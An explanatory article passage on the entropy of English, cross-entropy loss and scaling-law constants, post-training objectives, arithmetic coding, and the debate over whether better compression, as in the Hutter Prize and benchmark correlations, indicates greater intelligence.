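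The formula alone therefore isn't evidence of Shannon's influence. But his theory does add a limit, entropy, on how well any model can do. Comparing likelihoods shows which of two models fits a text better, but not how much room for improvement is left.

### Looking for the floor

A model's average code length on new English text gives only an upper bound on the entropy of English, because there is no direct way to separate that entropy from the extra length caused by the model's imperfect predictions.

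Scheibner and colleagues calculated the entropy of English per character, given the preceding text, with four models: OLMo 2 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and a model with 1.7 billion weights that they trained themselves. They used web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with summaries and analyses, and poetry. On web pages, three of the models gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters of context, and none of the results showed signs of leveling off by about 10,000. Shannon's results had appeared to level off near 100 letters, but that was the longest context he tested.

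Poetry had a longer code length, which did seem to level off, although those measurements stopped at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. The researchers could not tell whether poems have less long-range structure or the models had been trained on less poetry.

An upper bound on entropy can fall even if the entropy itself does not. A model might make poor use of the first 1,000 characters and only catch up later. The measurements also started near the beginning of each document, so longer contexts came with later positions, where the text may be easier to predict for other reasons. But the researchers also counted pairs of characters without a language model and found weak statistical links between characters thousands of positions apart in web text. These links could be indirect, for example because a page sticks to one topic, but they make a real decline in entropy more plausible. On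 Hilberg's curve, entropy would fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters, but the models' code length falls much more slowly.

Models may also have seen the test text during training, which would make it look too predictable. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, avoided this by using news articles published after the models' training data ended. The largest version of Google's Gemma 3 that they tested needed 0.717 bits per character. Volunteers who played Shannon's game with the same articles gave an upper bound of 1.83, or 1.20 without the worst 65% of sessions. The researchers suspect that the models are too closely fitted to news, which would make 0.717 a poor estimate for Ukrainian in general but still a fair upper bound for news.

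None of these measurements explains why the entropy of English is near one bit per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain it by how texts are organized. They had a language model divide each of 925 Reddit stories into a few meaningful chunks, then divide those chunks again, and so on down to single tokens, which turned each story into a tree. They compared these trees with a mathematical model that splits texts at random into up to K chunks at a time. The model fit the chunk sizes best with K = 4. Random trees of this kind have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the stories' measured code length of 2.56.

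The best K was two for children's stories written by AI, three for those written by people and six for modern poetry, and the measured code lengths rose in the same order. The pattern is especially striking because the researchers chose K from the chunk sizes and not from the code lengths. But a tree records only where a text divides, and many stories could have the same tree. If the tree accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, only 0.06 would be left for choosing the words, which is hard to believe. Real trees are probably less random than the model assumes, or the close match is partly a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues say that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world, and they do not present it as a full account of the entropy of language.

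### The constant in the scaling laws

Another way to estimate the floor is to train models of many sizes and extrapolate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a model called Chinchilla and a widely used formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other values come from fitting the formula to the losses of trained models, more than 400 of them in Chinchilla's case. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text.

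That would be true if the formula held at every scale and the models could learn the true probabilities. But E is extrapolated beyond all the data, so its estimated value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of large models less accurately the further it extrapolates from small ones. For web pages collected in August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed a floor of about 0.46 bits per character, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. One of the better models they tested, with 9.7 billion weights, scored 0.64 bits per character. They call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

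The constant also seems to depend on the type of model. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher constant for them than for ordinary language models. The entropy of a text can't depend on the model used to measure it. Part of the difference may come from the diffusion loss, which is usually only an upper bound on the code length.

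*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the floor as the uncertainty that remains given the input, so more relevant information can lower it. If the entropy of English keeps falling as context grows beyond 10,000 characters, a constant fitted to models with shorter contexts will be higher than the entropy rate. E is best understood as an estimate of the lowest loss for one kind of model, text and context length.

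The curves may come from the statistics of language. Links between distant words are weak, so a model needs more text to detect them. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how quickly these links weaken in a collection of simple AI-written stories. They predicted that doubling the context a model can use takes about 3.4 times as much training text, and that ten times as much text removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Their predictions matched the training runs without adjustment, though only for contexts of a few tens of tokens. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling laws, starting from Hilberg's idea about how entropy grows with the length of a text, but does not explain why language behaves that way.

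### After pretraining

Developers in 2026 still use cross-entropy for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Sometimes they train the model to match a larger model's probabilities instead of the actual next token, as Meta did in part for Llama 3.2 1B. The loss is still a cross-entropy, with the larger model's probabilities as p.

After pretraining alone, a model imitates the text it was trained on, and Williamson warns that it is likely to produce insults and lies about as often as they appear on the internet. Developers therefore continue with post-training. For the chat version of OLMo 2 1B, this began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which normally uses the same loss as pretraining. Preference optimization came next. It uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

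The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Here the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The goal is to maximize the average reward:

J = Σ q(y | x) R(y)

In this formula, x is the question, y is a possible answer and R(y) is its reward. There is no correct next token to predict, so two correct solutions to a math problem earn the same reward even if one is worded in a way that almost nobody would write. Post-training can therefore make a model better at solving problems but worse at predicting ordinary text, which is why Lavreniuk and colleagues tested models from before instruction tuning. Many reward-based methods also penalize moving too far from an earlier version of the model, usually measuring that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

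## Does better compression mean greater intelligence?

Because a language model's loss is a code length, pretraining makes the model a better compressor, even if nobody uses it as one. Some researchers go further and treat compression as a measure of intelligence, or even as its core.

### Turning predictions into a file

The identical twin in Shannon's thought experiment rebuilt a passage from a list of right and wrong guesses. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, uses probabilities instead. It represents a whole message as an interval between 0 and 1, and each new letter multiplies the interval's width by that letter's probability.

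Take Shannon's three-letter language again. Suppose the sender and receiver both know that the last letter was A, and the sender wants to add BACB. After an A, the letter B has a probability of 0.8 and C has 0.2, so B gets the interval from 0 to 0.8 and C gets the rest. The sender keeps B's part, divides it among the letters that can follow B, and carries on in the same way:

| Letter | Probability | Interval | Width | Code length (bits) |
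|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (after A) | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| A (after B) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| C (after A) | 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.4 | 0.08 | 2.32 |
| B (after C) | 0.4 | 0.36 to 0.392 | 0.032 | 1.32 |

The final width is the product of the four probabilities, so −log₂ 0.032 equals the sum of the four code lengths, 4.97 bits. The sender now needs a binary fraction that identifies this interval. No five-digit string would work, but every number that begins 0.011000 in binary lies between 0.375 and 0.390625, inside the interval, so the sender transmits 011000.

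The receiver runs the same model. The digits stand for 0.375, which is below 0.8, so the first letter is B. Dividing the interval again gives A, then C, then B. (The receiver also has to know when to stop, for example from a count of the letters.)

The message took six bits, about one more than the sum of the code lengths. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) puts the excess at fewer than two bits for an entire message, so it hardly matters for a long text. But the sender and receiver must calculate exactly the same probabilities. The software for *cmix-obias*, a program that compresses Wikipedia, includes a three-second test of whether a processor estimates reciprocals in the same way as the original machine.

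### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, gave the link between compression and intelligence a mathematical basis in the early 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print the results of a million coin tosses. A program can be much shorter than its output only if it uses some regularity in that output.

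To predict what comes after the data x, Solomonoff considered every program p whose output begins with x, and gave each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length ℓ(p):

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next symbol is b is then M(xb)/M(x). Simple explanations get the most weight, but if they don't fit the data, the prediction depends on longer ones.

Suppose a program of K bits can calculate the true probabilities of the data. It contributes to the sum with a weight of about 2^(−K), so M(x) is at least about 2^(−K) times the true probability of x. Coding the data with Solomonoff's method therefore takes at most about K bits more in total than coding it with the true probabilities, however much data arrives. The method's predictions become nearly as good as the true probabilities, without anyone specifying what kind of process produced the data.

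Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, added action to this theory around 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's weights to estimate the reward that each possible course of action would bring, and chooses the best. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. An agent scores well by achieving goals in many environments, with simple ones counting most. AIXI bases its predictions on short descriptions, but it also needs a goal and a search for the best action.

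No algorithm can find the shortest program for every piece of data, so the theory is not a practical test of intelligence. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed using text compression instead. Predicting text as well as a person, Mahoney argues, is "equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". He reasons that a machine that knew the probability of every possible conversation could calculate how likely a person would be to give each reply to a question, and could therefore converse like a person and pass Turing's test. Compression can also be scored without a human judge. But his argument applies to a predictor as good as a person, and it does not establish that a program that makes a file 1% smaller is slightly more intelligent.

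### Paying for smaller files

Hutter has offered money for compressing Wikipedia since 2006 through the Hutter Prize. According to the contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the reason is that "being able to compress well is closely related to acting intelligently." Contestants currently try to shrink enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of Wikipedia.

An entry's size includes the compressed file and the program that decompresses it. Otherwise, a contestant could store the original text in the decompressor and submit an empty file. A winning entry in 2017, for an earlier file of 100 million bytes, had a compressed file of 15,242,496 bytes and a decompressor of 42,448 bytes.

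In April 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per byte of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with the program *fx2-cmix*, beating the previous record by 1.59% and winning €7,950. Programs must use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and finish in about 50 hours. The *cmix-obias* team, whose program builds on *fx2-cmix*, has since prepared another submission.

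The Hutter Prize rules let contestants tune a program to enwik9, even if it fails on every other file. The changes in *fx2-cmix* include some language processing, but also a new order for the articles and a transformation specific to Wikipedia. These may save bytes without making the program any more generally intelligent.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the decompressor's size toward the total prevents memorization but also excludes the large models that now dominate AI. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. The essay proposes testing models on future changes to Wikipedia instead, because they cannot have memorized them.

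*tufazip* (He, 2026) partly avoids the need to store a model's weights with the compressed text. Its compressor is a transformer with 163 million weights, which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, about three times the size of a good compressed file. But *tufazip* includes only a 4.33-megabyte starting model, which continues to train on the text while compressing it. The decompressor repeats the same training on the text it has already recovered, so it ends up with the same weights.

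The total was 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte. This would have beaten the prize record, but Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that the program needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week. He entered it in Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses the same file and also counts the decompressor. It ranked second in September 2026, but by late November a dozen compressors could beat it, none of which relied on a neural network alone.

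### Evidence from language models

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla as a compressor in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The model was trained mainly on text, but with arithmetic coding it compressed small pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, achieved 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC 30.3%. Chinchilla probably managed this by adapting its predictions to patterns in the data it had just processed.

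Counting the model's size as part of the compressed output reverses the result. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so for a gigabyte of data, the model and the compressed file together are more than 140 times as large as the original. The model adds less per gigabyte if it compresses far more data, and most people who use a language model want it for many tasks. But if its size isn't counted, good compression could come from what the model has stored about similar data. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) found that a language model compressed some unstructured English less than half as well as plain English, while traditional compressors were much less sensitive to the type of data.

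Compression also predicts how well models do on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured the code length per character of 31 public models on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. Each set had about 100 million characters or more, and every model had a context of 1,900 tokens. They compared the code lengths with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning.

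The correlation was −0.93, so models with shorter code lengths got higher scores. Predictions of a model's average score from a straight-line fit were typically off by about three percentage points. The text had to match the subject of the test, though. Code length on mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores much better than code length on web pages did. Huang and colleagues left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they found signs that the models had trained on benchmark questions. Code length has an advantage here because collecting new text is easier than writing a new benchmark.

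Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that the straight line did not work for newer coding models. They tested writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, in several programming languages, and measured code length on 17 million characters of code that the models had not trained on. Their results fit the form

log C ≈ a − b × (bits per character)

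where C is the average score and a and b are constants. Each reduction of a given size in code length multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. The correlation was −0.956, and the typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. Errors in a logarithm and errors in a score are not in the same units, however, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. The curve also has to flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. Its shape may depend more on the difficulty of the benchmarks than on anything about intelligence.

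Qin and Zhang extended the measure to agent systems, in which a model works with tools. They assumed that the sender and receiver share the whole system, and measured a tool's value by how many bits it saved in reconstructing a target.

| Target | Tool | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
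| Hidden parts of proteins | A related protein | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Text written backward | A program that reverses it | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |

This can reveal progress that success rates miss. If a tool raises the probability of a correct answer from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, both look like zero in any realistic test, but the tool has saved 90 bits. The experiments were small, using, for example, 100 chess games and 100 questions. Because shared tools add nothing to the bit count, a system that looked up every answer would seem extremely intelligent. The chess result measures how well the system predicts people's moves, not how well it plays.

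### What a shorter code can miss

A correlation between compression and test scores does not make them the same thing. All the models Huang and colleagues tested were neural networks trained to predict text, and more computing power would tend to improve both their code lengths and their scores. Huang and colleagues point out that the pattern held across companies, training data and designs, including Jamba, which is only partly a transformer. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model family, but a common cause such as computing power could still explain it.

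A language model can become better at predicting text, and therefore at compressing it, while becoming worse at tests of language understanding and knowledge. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models on 10 billion tokens of books and varied how much text the models could use as context. Loss on other texts was lowest with training contexts of about 8,192 tokens, but test scores peaked at about 2,048. The researchers suggest that a model stores less knowledge in its weights when the context already supplies it. Their largest model had only 750 million weights and the test questions were short, so the effect may differ in larger systems.

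Average loss also gives every bit the same importance. Suppose a proof has a code length of 2,000 bits, and its conclusion depends on one minus sign. Raising the probability of the correct sign from 1% to 99% saves only 6.6 bits, about 0.3% of the total. A model could save as much by predicting the author's punctuation slightly better. Supporters of the compression test can reply that the savings from spelling and punctuation eventually run out, so further savings have to come from facts and reasoning. This is plausible for large models, but Hutter Prize entrants still gained from reordering articles 18 years after the prize began.

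Reinforcement learning can make a model more skilled without improving its compression of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only models that had not gone through post-training, citing the common belief that models acquire most of their intelligence in pretraining. Some gains after pretraining come from making existing skills usable. On one coding test, the model StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers, but only one after Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained it on the expected format. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to find solutions that no person has written down, while training it to predict human text rewards it for reproducing human mistakes.

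One response is to measure the code length of success rather than of one particular text. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the code length falls from 10 bits to 1. This keeps the connection between probability and code length, but somebody has to decide what counts as success, so it loses much of the appeal of a test that needs only raw text.

### Learning, understanding and time

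The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By that standard, two models with the same loss are not equally intelligent if one needed a hundred times as much training text, but Huang and colleagues' measure would not distinguish between them.

A compressor that learns as it goes answers part of this objection. Its file includes the extra bits caused by every early mistake, so a fast learner produces a smaller file than a slow one that eventually makes the same predictions. *tufazip* works this way, apart from its small starting model. But it learns from a billion bytes of one encyclopedia, whereas Chollet is interested in unfamiliar tasks with few examples. His formal definition uses the lengths of programs, so he objects mainly to measuring finished skill. The same objection applies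 to Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores an agent on what it achieves without adjusting for the knowledge it started with.

Another objection is that a model can fit the statistics of text without understanding it. Shannon's theory leaves out meaning, so a short code does not by itself imply understanding. Supporters of Hutter's view have a good answer to the suspicion that a compressor might just be memorizing. A table of replies to every possible conversation would be impossibly large, so a short program that predicts them must use general rules. That answer doesn't apply to a 140-gigabyte model if its size is left out of the compressed total, although testing the model on new text helps. Compression is relevant evidence if understanding means being able to use such rules, but neither a file size nor a test score can settle the question if understanding requires conscious experience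 or a connection between words and the things they refer to.

The theory is weakest in its treatment of computing time. If someone encrypts Wikipedia with a good cipher and a short key, the result still has a short description, consisting of a compressed Wikipedia, the key and the encryption program. But no practical compressor could distinguish it from random digits, and searching for the key would take longer than the age of the universe. AIXI would find the pattern only because Hutter gave it unlimited computation. He has also described versions with time limits, but then someone must decide how much extra time a shorter description is worth. On Mahoney's benchmark, *tufazip*'s total is more than five million bytes smaller than that of *fx2-cmix*, but the Hutter Prize's limits make *tufazip* ineligible.
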